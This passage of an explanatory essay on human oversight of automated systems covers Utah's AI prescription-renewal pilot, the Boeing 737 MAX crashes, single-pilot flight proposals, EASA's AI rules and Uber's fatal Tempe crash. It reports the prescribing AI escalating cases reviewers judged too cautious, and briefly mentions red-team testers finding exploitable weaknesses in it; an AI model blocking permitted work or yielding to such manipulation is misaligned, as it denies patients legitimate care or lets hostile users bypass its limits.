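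The agreement does not stop anyone harmed by the AI from seeking compensation from Doctronic, but the company's terms of service limited what patients could claim. In a memorandum of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) found that the terms disclaimed liability for medical malpractice and denied that a doctor–patient relationship existed. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If a court upheld the cap, a patient who had paid $4 for a harmful renewal could have claimed at most $200.

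The office proposed that the company delete the malpractice clause and stop applying the cap to renewals, since the AI was in effect exercising clinical judgement. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the medical board, lists changes to the terms among the improvements to the pilot. But according to Nonalgorithmic's summary, an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* at the end of August still described terms that capped damages, denied a doctor–patient relationship and required individual arbitration. The article may have been based on an earlier version of the terms.

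They also wrote that when an automated renewal goes wrong, the developer, the pharmacy and the state may each bear some responsibility, as may a doctor who checked only earlier renewals and even the patient, for having accepted the terms. When an ordinary renewal goes wrong, a patient would usually first seek redress from one doctor, who has a licence and an insurer.

Doctronic carries malpractice insurance for its AI. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* quotes Michelle Mello, a law professor there, as saying that courts have not worked out who is liable, mostly because nobody has brought them the question. Mello, who also sits on the state's health AI advisory group, considers most of the drugs low-risk but warns that one approved use of AI can quickly lead to many more.

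### The first five months

In May, the state published Doctronic's early results from phase one. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. Between them, the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI escalated the other 28% of cases, and reviewers considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and the rest too cautious.

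Applied to 1,000 cases, those percentages give the following picture.

| The AI's decision | Reviewers' view | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agrees | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wants more information, second approves | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor approves | 22 |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Too cautious | 87 |

Doctronic has publicly cited 97% agreement with human doctors. The 91% figure is the fairer measure, because the second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI. The second review could therefore only raise the agreement rate. If second doctors had also checked the 655 renewals that the first approved, they would probably have questioned some of those.

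Some disagreement is normal. In most of the disputed cases, the second doctor agreed with the AI rather than the first doctor, and according to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. These results are less reassuring because the reviewers were the company's own doctors and judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If the chatbot failed to ask about a new illness, the reviewer might not have known about it.

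Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but does not give the number of cases. If the sample were 250 recommended renewals, 91% agreement would be consistent with a true agreement rate of about 87% to 94%.

Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, according to Nonalgorithmic, but the AI completed fewer than 600. That is about a quarter, much lower than the 72% in the early results. The data came from Doctronic's reports to the state, which journalists at the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the public radio station KUER published on 22 October. The two percentages probably count different things, since the requests would include people who gave up halfway, failed an identity check or asked for a drug that was not on the list, and who therefore never received a decision. If so, the most common outcome was neither a renewal nor a medical refusal, which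 weakens the claim that the service makes it easier to get medicine.

In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. If those 13 were among the roughly 600 completed requests, they make up just over 2%, close to the 3% that neither doctor approved in the early results. Phase one is meant to stop such renewals before they reach a pharmacy, but most of them would go through in phase three.

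### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the trial immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They wrote that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may spend months or years on outdated treatment. They also complained that they had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. More than ten weeks had passed between the signing of the agreement and the announcement, so the state had time to consult them.

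The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the AI office and the licensing division replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They pointed out that the board's role is advisory and objected that it had written the letter outside a public meeting. Their main reason for continuing was that the trial was still in phase one, in which a doctor reviews every renewal, so in their view it already met the normal standard of care.

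This answers the board's most urgent worry, but only for phase one. The board objected to refills without a doctor's judgement, which are the agreement's plan for phase three. The trials of doctors with flawed AI advice also showed that a doctor's signature doesn't guarantee safety. The state defends the trial as safe because doctors review everything, but this conflicts with the purpose of the project, since Doctronic promises to relieve doctors of that work.

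The board compared the AI with an ideal renewal. In practice, according to the AI office's May memorandum, a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. The memorandum also cites a 2023 estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Without the AI, some of them may go without the drug.

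That comparison needs evidence about patients, and the state had little. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. The office had heard of advantages such as service in several languages and at any hour.

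The office had also received no reports of serious safety incidents. But the agreement requires Doctronic to report only harm "of which Participant becomes aware". If a patient's blood pressure falls dangerously low and they go to a hospital that doesn't know about Doctronic, the company may never find out.

### Blood tests and medical records

The strongest clinical objection is that the AI may lack the information it needs to renew a prescription safely. Lisinopril can harm the kidneys or raise potassium to dangerous levels, and doctors use blood tests to check for both. The chatbot can ask the woman whether she has had her tests, but she may not remember the results or understand them. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* article found nothing in the public documents to show that the system could see laboratory results or doctors' notes, and it points out that rules cannot escalate a case based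 on data the system does not see.

In its May memorandum, the AI office considered three responses. The first was to require Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical record or hold a free video consultation before renewing a prescription. The second was to require it to recommend one of these steps and write down why a patient declined. The third was to let the trial continue unchanged. The office chose the second because a strict requirement might exclude people with no regular doctor, whom the service could help most.

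The office conceded that the trial covers long-term illness, where past records matter most. It relied on the drug list to limit the risk, since the list supposedly excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart-failure drug, both of which need blood tests for safe use. The memorandum itself proposes blood tests for patients taking certain blood thinners or chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

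The office also proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, after members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about it and other drugs. Patients on blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. The state's slides confirm that one drug came off the list, so the critics changed the trial, but only after it had begun.

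### The FDA and the security test

A state can suspend only its own rules, and the agreement leaves federal law in force. The Associated Press reported in July that federal law does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene (carried by KUER, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). In phase three the AI advises no doctor, so the exemption for software that advises doctors would be hard to apply. If the FDA does nothing, a system that renews about 190 drugs will face less federal scrutiny than software that looks for one eye disease. The agency could also change its mind, and its signal does not give Doctronic the safety evidence that an FDA review would require.

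An outside group tested the system's security by *red teaming*, or deliberately trying to make it misbehave. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the testers found possible weaknesses that someone with hostile intent could exploit. The office concluded that its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard limits blocked renewals of controlled drugs. That is plausible, because few people would go to much trouble to trick an AI into renewing a routine prescription, such as one for blood-pressure tablets. A patient might still lie about side effects to keep a drug they want, but patients can also lie to doctors.

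The state also began an independent review of Doctronic's data. By November, the state was relying on ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor, according to Nonalgorithmic. Outside volunteers are better reviewers than the company's own doctors if they can see more than the AI's summary of each case.

### Where the trial stood in late 2026

The trial was still in phase one at the time of the last clear report. About seven months after launch, Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that there were still "doctors in the loop". The company had nearly 600 completed requests by September, so it may well have reached the threshold if that was 250 patients in all, but probably not if it was 250 for each group of drugs. It is unclear whether phase two began in the autumn.

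The agreement's legal status is also unclear. It ran for 12 months from the final signature, until about 24 October 2026, and Doctronic could request one extension of up to 12 months at least 30 days before the end. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the pilot as still running under a sandbox agreement. That suggests the state granted an extension, but the article does not mention one, and officials may have counted the year from the January launch.

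Utah has also approved other trials. A second company, Legion Health, is allowed to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, with doctors reviewing the first 250 requests. Its system must hand over to a clinician at once if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. In October 2026 the state added three pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). They include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and this time the state announced outside evaluators at the start (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Doctronic's trial had relied on its own doctors' assessments for months before anyone outside the company began to check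 them.

### What would count as review

On 24 November the AI office published a draft law for the legislature's 2027 session that defines "meaningful review". According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft requires a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect, and to have the authority to change or reject it. The draft excludes checking only a sample, checking afterwards, and letting the output go ahead unless a clinician stops it, which is level 6 on the scale by Parasuraman and colleagues. It also excludes review by someone with too many cases, too little time or too little information.

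By that definition, only phase one of Doctronic's trial could include meaningful review, and then only if the doctors had enough time and information. Phase two relies on later checks and phase three on samples. The draft would still allow such systems, but only under a temporary sandbox agreement. Utah has not decided what should follow. In its slides, the state asks the medical board to help assess several long-term models, including one in which an AI would train, complete a "digital residency" and then hold something like a doctor's licence.

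The draft is firmer about malpractice liability, which no sandbox agreement could waive. If an AI acts before a clinician reviews its decision, the developer and anyone else who controls the system could face a malpractice claim as if they were health care providers. An injured patient could recover the full amount from any one of them, so the woman with the lisinopril prescription could be paid without first working out which party made the mistake. But the draft does not yet have a bill number, and the office calls it "not set in stone".

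## The Boeing 737 MAX and the pilot as the last safeguard

Utah's draft law would count a doctor's review only if the doctor had enough time and information. Aviation regulators faced the same issue after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The flight-control software involved, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), followed fixed rules that engineers had written, so it was conventional automation and not AI. The crashes matter for human oversight because Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had accepted the design assuming that pilots would correct MCAS if it went wrong.

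### How one sensor pushed the nose down

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and their housings tend to push the nose up further when it is already high. MCAS countered this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

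The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, examined the design in 2019. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* describes how MCAS worked, and a faulty sensor could set off this sequence:

1. The sensor shows a much steeper angle than the true one.
2. The pilots, flying by hand after take-off, retract the flaps. MCAS can now operate.
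3. MCAS turns the stabiliser for up to ten seconds, and the nose drops.
4. A pilot presses the trim switches on the control wheel, which stop MCAS and turn the stabiliser back.
5. Five seconds after the pilot releases the switches, the sensor still shows a steep angle and MCAS pushes the nose down again.

Nothing limited the number of repetitions. Pilots could end them with two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor, but this also disabled the trim switches on the control wheel. They then had to turn a separate wheel by hand to move the stabiliser.

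The faulty reading also set off the captain's stall warning, which makes the control column vibrate. It produced false speed and altitude readings on the captain's side, which set off more alerts. The pilots therefore had several apparent problems at once, and most of the warnings did not point to the stabiliser.

### What three crews did

| Flight | Response to MCAS | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the crash | Used the cutout switches and trimmed by hand | Landed safely |
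| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Countered more than 20 nose-down movements but did not use the cutout switches | Crashed, killing 189 people |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Used the cutout switches, then apparently reconnected the motor | Crashed, killing 157 people |

The first crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain switched off the trim motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit reportedly helped diagnose the problem. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light. Indonesian investigators found that the crew had not reported the vibrating control column or that they had used the cutout switches, so the next crew did not learn that switching off the motor had worked.

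On the next flight, the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS, though they had no way of knowing why. Once they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement until the last few.

The Ethiopian crew had more information. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual, with a description of the symptoms and instructions to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The crew discussed the switches and used them after the second nose-down movement. But the stabiliser was still badly out of position, and the first officer reported that the manual wheel did not work. The aircraft was flying very fast, which makes the wheel extremely hard to turn. The flight recorder showed two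 brief uses of the electric trim about half a minute before impact, so someone had probably reconnected the motor. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Investigators disagreed about how much the Ethiopian pilots contributed to the crash. Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, blamed MCAS. The NTSB accepted that MCAS contributed but objected that the report neglected the crew's handling, including their failure to reduce engine power. Better handling might have saved the flight, but Boeing had designed the aircraft for ordinary airline crews, and this crew had at least begun the procedure intended for such an emergency.

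### The assumption about pilots' reactions

Manufacturers rate how dangerous each possible failure would be, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated a false MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, take "immediate action" to reduce the forces on the controls, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

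Under the FAA's guidance, a "major" failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic one should occur less than once in a billion hours, and no single fault should be able to cause it. False activation of MCAS was rated "major". If it happened once in 100,000 hours, pilots would have to recover 9,999 times out of 10,000 to meet the catastrophic standard. Only one of the three crews in the table recovered, though three flights are far too few to estimate a rate.

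Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would and observing how pilots responded. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the pilots felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn, but had no stall warning or conflicting airspeed readings. After Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, pilots assessed it again in a simulator, and the rating stayed the same.

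Investigators for the US House transportation committee later found that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had described the outcome as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds.

The NTSB concluded in September 2019 that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts might affect pilots. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described "a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX" and what the crews faced, in remarks quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. The board recommended that manufacturers of all large airliners account for every alert a failure could trigger. It also asked the FAA to develop better ways of testing assumptions about pilots, and to require systems that show a crew what to do first. The FAA and the industry had already warned in a joint 2002 study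 that methods for assessing human error were unsatisfactory.

After the first crash, the FAA again relied on pilots. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a software fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said the calculation assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and the second crash came three months after the estimate.

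### Why pilots did not know about MCAS

Before the Lion Air crash, airlines' MAX manuals and training did not explain MCAS. The Jakarta Post (2019) reported that Indonesian investigators concluded this had made it harder for crews to respond properly. Boeing said pilots did not need to know about MCAS because they would treat a malfunction like any other runaway stabiliser. Leaving some software out of a manual is reasonable, since one that described every piece would be unusable. But a runaway stabiliser usually moves continuously, while MCAS stopped and started again, and pilots who did not know MCAS existed could not watch for its failures.

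Boeing also had a commercial reason to say little about MCAS. It had promised airlines that pilots of earlier 737s could switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. According to the House committee, Boeing staff had discussed in 2013 how presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more demanding certification and training.

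In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the manual. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training believed it operated only in rare, high-speed conditions, and agreed. Meanwhile, Boeing was extending MCAS to low speeds and increasing how far it could move the stabiliser at a time, from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. In November 2016 Forkner told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. The officials did not learn of the change until after the Lion Air crash.

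### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to employees of the aircraft's manufacturer. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 such employees at Boeing. Delegation is practical because the manufacturer's engineers know the design best and the FAA could not afford to hire an equivalent staff. But Boeing paid and managed the people checking its work on the FAA's behalf. The House committee found that four of them knew about the slow simulator response and never reported it to the FAA.

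A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators reported in October 2019 that extensive delegation did not in itself compromise safety if the FAA was sufficiently involved. But it found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. As an overseer, the FAA therefore had the authority to reject the design but lacked the information it needed to use that authority.

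Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which kept delegation but restricted it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who do the delegated work, and the law forbids managers to interfere with them. Manufacturers must disclose more about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must also review the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before delegating its approval.

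The Act required newly certified airliners to have alerting systems that help pilots prioritise, with a deadline in December 2022 for designs already in progress. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, so Congress exempted them that month on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements to the whole MAX fleet. One argument for the exemption was that different alerts could confuse pilots who move between versions of the MAX. But it left the newest versions without the full system that Congress had required two years earlier.

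### Who answered for the crashes

The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. It agreed the same day to defer prosecution, and Boeing admitted responsibility. The $2.5 billion settlement included $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of about $244 million.

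Forkner was the only individual to stand trial. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes to MCAS and that prosecutors were making him a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022. Boeing had admitted that its employees deceived the regulator, but no court convicted anyone of doing so. The case partly resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, because prosecutors pursued an employee who dealt with the FAA while the people who chose to have MCAS rely on a single sensor faced no charges. However, Forkner was not operating the aircraft.

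Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed on the Ethiopian flight, and in return the families gave up claims for punitive damages. It settled most of the lawsuits over both crashes. In November 2025 the first jury to decide one of these cases awarded more than $28 million to the family of a passenger. Without admitting wrongdoing, Boeing and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $200 million and $1 million respectively to settle US regulators' claims that they had misled investors about the MAX's safety.

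The criminal case reopened in May 2024, when the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate fraud-prevention programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, partly because of a diversity provision. Fortune (2025) reports that the delay helped Boeing. By May 2025 prosecutors had agreed to drop the charge if Boeing paid or invested a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures. Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor.

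O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He said he had no authority to refuse, even though the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Fifth Circuit appeals court rejected the families' challenge on 31 March 2026. It held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that their objections to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered because that agreement had lapsed, and that it had no power to review the decision to drop the charge. The same court had told them in 2023 that their challenge was premature. Their lawyer called this a bait-and-switch in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). In May the court declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Prosecutors can refile the charge if Boeing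 breaks the new agreement.

In its summary of the facts, the appeals court attributes the crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes" to MCAS. This explanation fits the Ethiopian flight poorly, since the crew used the recommended switches. It also leaves out MCAS's reliance on a single sensor.

### Flying with one pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have since proposed relying on one pilot where airlines now use two. Long-haul flights often carry three or four pilots so that two can always be in the cockpit while the others rest. Under *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, allowing airlines to use smaller crews. Single-pilot flight from take-off to landing might follow.

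The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for long periods of cruise, and that new systems, procedures and training can make up for the absent pilot. The history of the MAX partly supports them, because Boeing's main repair was better automation. Boeing said MCAS would now operate only if both sensors agreed, would respond only once to a false reading, and would never be too strong for pilots to override with the control column. A simple comparison of two sensors would have protected both flights more reliably than the crews could. The 2002 study also found that human performance was still the dominant factor in accidents.

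Pilots reply that accident statistics record their mistakes but not the failures they correct, such as the one the first Lion Air crew handled. That crew's experience also shows the value of another person in the cockpit. Pilots' unions' interest in protecting jobs does not make the argument wrong.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to test whether the proposal could be as safe as flying with two pilots. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that equal safety could not currently be demonstrated. They drew on interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments in which one pilot flew alone for up to 150 minutes at a time.

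A sleeping colleague is a poor backup in an emergency. People can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, and the trial procedure barred the woken pilot from taking part in decisions for the first 15 minutes. Most participants found this rule hard to follow, and several thought it unrealistic, particularly if the woken pilot was the captain. An emergency may also leave less than 15 minutes to act. The captain of Air France 447 had gone to rest shortly before the flight's final minutes, and that flight still had two pilots at the controls.

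The researchers also found nothing that could fully replace the second pilot's checks. In one simulator session, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the error was corrected only when the other pilot returned. A second pilot can also notice when the other falls ill. In an earlier simulation, colleagues noticed after about 90 seconds on average, and current sensors are less accurate than a person at detecting subtle illness. Healthy pilots also need the toilet about every two hours, and someone flying alone could not leave the seat.

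The researchers could not assess some of the planned systems because the manufacturers had not given them details, so their conclusion falls short of a finding that the idea is unsafe. In one experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest, but the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. The researchers expected no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours.

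EASA accepted the conclusion and decided to concentrate on "smart cockpit" technology for two-pilot crews. It would consider removing a pilot only after systems that monitor alertness or reduce workload had proved beneficial with two pilots on board. This seems the right order, because a second pilot can catch the new system's mistakes while the airline gathers evidence about it. Pilots' representatives welcomed the outcome, but a statement from their international federation, carried in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, called it "not a final verdict" and warned against compromising safety for "commercial convenience". Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expects that projects such as Airbus's DragonFly, which tests advanced cockpit automation, may remain at the research stage for some years.

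### Europe's proposed rules for AI in aviation

EASA is also writing rules for AI in aircraft, which the EU's AI Act regulates only through sector law. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They build on its 2024 guidance, which classified systems by how they divide authority between people and AI.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
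| 1A: augmentation | Supports the person with information | Decides and acts |
| 1B: assistance | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Decides and acts |
| 2A: cooperation | Can carry out tasks assigned to it | Directs, oversees and can override |
| 2B: collaboration | Works with the person towards a shared goal | Shares the work, oversees and can override |
| 3A: advanced automation | Decides and acts | Monitors remotely and safeguards |
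| 3B: advanced automation | Decides and acts | Is not involved |

The November proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. At Level 2, the system may choose and carry out an action on its own, but the person must have "full oversight", be able to override it at any time and remain accountable. MCAS, though not AI, divided authority in much the same way, since it acted alone and the pilots could in principle override it. But they could not have had full oversight of it, because they had never heard of the software.

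The 2024 guidance also keeps machine learning out of the most safety-critical functions until regulators have more experience with it. In practice, this excludes components whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The limit therefore depends on the same kind of rating that went wrong with the MAX. Taken alone, Boeing's "major" rating for normal flight would have put MCAS within the permitted range. A manufacturer that is too optimistic about pilots could underestimate the danger of an AI system and place it in a category that EASA accepts.

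EASA seems aware of the problem. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) states that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggests asking whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. Answering that seriously for an AI version of MCAS would require testing ordinary airline pilots in a simulator, with a realistic fault and every alarm it would set off.

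In an EASA survey, aviation professionals rated their acceptance of eight imagined uses of AI at 4.4 out of 7 on average, but about two-thirds rejected at least one. They worried about accountability and, like Bainbridge, about people losing skills.

In June 2026 EASA published draft guidance, open for comment until 12 August, that extends to Level 3, where the person may be elsewhere or absent (EASA 2026). The agency had already acknowledged that moving authority to the machine at this level would require it to reconsider who is accountable. In its paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA lists who remains responsible under advanced automation as a question authorities should ask companies, but does not answer it.

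## Drivers who must watch the car: the Uber crash in Tempe and Tesla's Autopilot

EASA can ask whether a pilot's role is realistic before it approves an aircraft. American regulators do not approve new car designs in advance. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and in 2018 no such standard covered automated driving, so Uber and Tesla could decide how far to rely on a person to watch the road. In a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, that person was a trained employee in a test car, and in another in Key Largo, Florida, it was a customer in his own car.

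### What the Uber car detected

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system was travelling through Tempe at about 45 mph. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat and was the only person in the car. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing her bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

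| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Changes the label to unknown object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes the label to bicycle | Still looking down |
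| 1.5 | Labels her an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path, and delays emergency braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the object's label changed. It assumed that an object newly labelled as unknown was stationary and that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. For about four seconds, it therefore tracked a woman walking towards the car's path without predicting that she would reach it.

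The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have predicted that she would cross there, because Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them. Uber later simulated the same scenario with a newer version of the software, which recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

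### Why the car did not brake

Uber delayed emergency braking because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If avoiding a collision required very hard or abrupt braking, the software waited for one second. This gave it time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the second began. If braking could still prevent the collision after that, the car braked hard. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead of braking as hard as it could to soften the impact.

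The Volvo also had a collision warning and automatic emergency brakes, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its standard system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

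After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority, and kept both systems on. It also removed the one-second delay. The conflict between the two systems was therefore solvable, but before the crash Uber had dealt with it by relying on the operator.

### What the operator was doing

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Video from inside the car showed her looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no such activity. Her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous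 Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. In a test at the site four days later, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away. The car's video makes the road look much darker than it was.

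Uber had made inattention more likely and harder to detect. About five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second employee in each car. It filmed the operators but rarely checked the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, in less than a year it had caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings, and the company had rewarded her for good performance in late 2017.

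Uber also required a break only after four and a half hours of driving, nine times the half-hour limit from the vigilance experiments. But fatigue from watching does not explain this crash well, because the streaming began before the car reached a public road. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and that experience may have convinced her that she did not need to watch the car.

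### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the fact that Herzberg was impaired by drugs and crossed outside a crosswalk. Arizona had no process for reviewing a company's safety plans before the company tested self-driving cars, and still had none when the board reported 20 months after the crash. The board does not assign legal fault, and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

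The local prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, so they had another county decide whether to charge the company. In a one-page letter, that county's attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but did not explain why. She returned the case for further review and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would have seen, because the video probably did not show the scene accurately.

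Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona.

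Elish saw a moral crumple zone forming here, but Vasquez had more power to prevent the death than the pilots of Air France 447 had to save their aircraft, because she could have put her phone away. The stronger criticism of the outcome is that Uber knew its operators used phones and removed safeguards that would have mattered when an operator was using one. Because the family settled, no jury decided how much of the fault was Uber's.

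### What Autopilot did at Key Largo

A jury divided the fault for the crash in Florida. The undisputed facts come mainly from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling by Beth Bloom, a federal judge in southern Florida.

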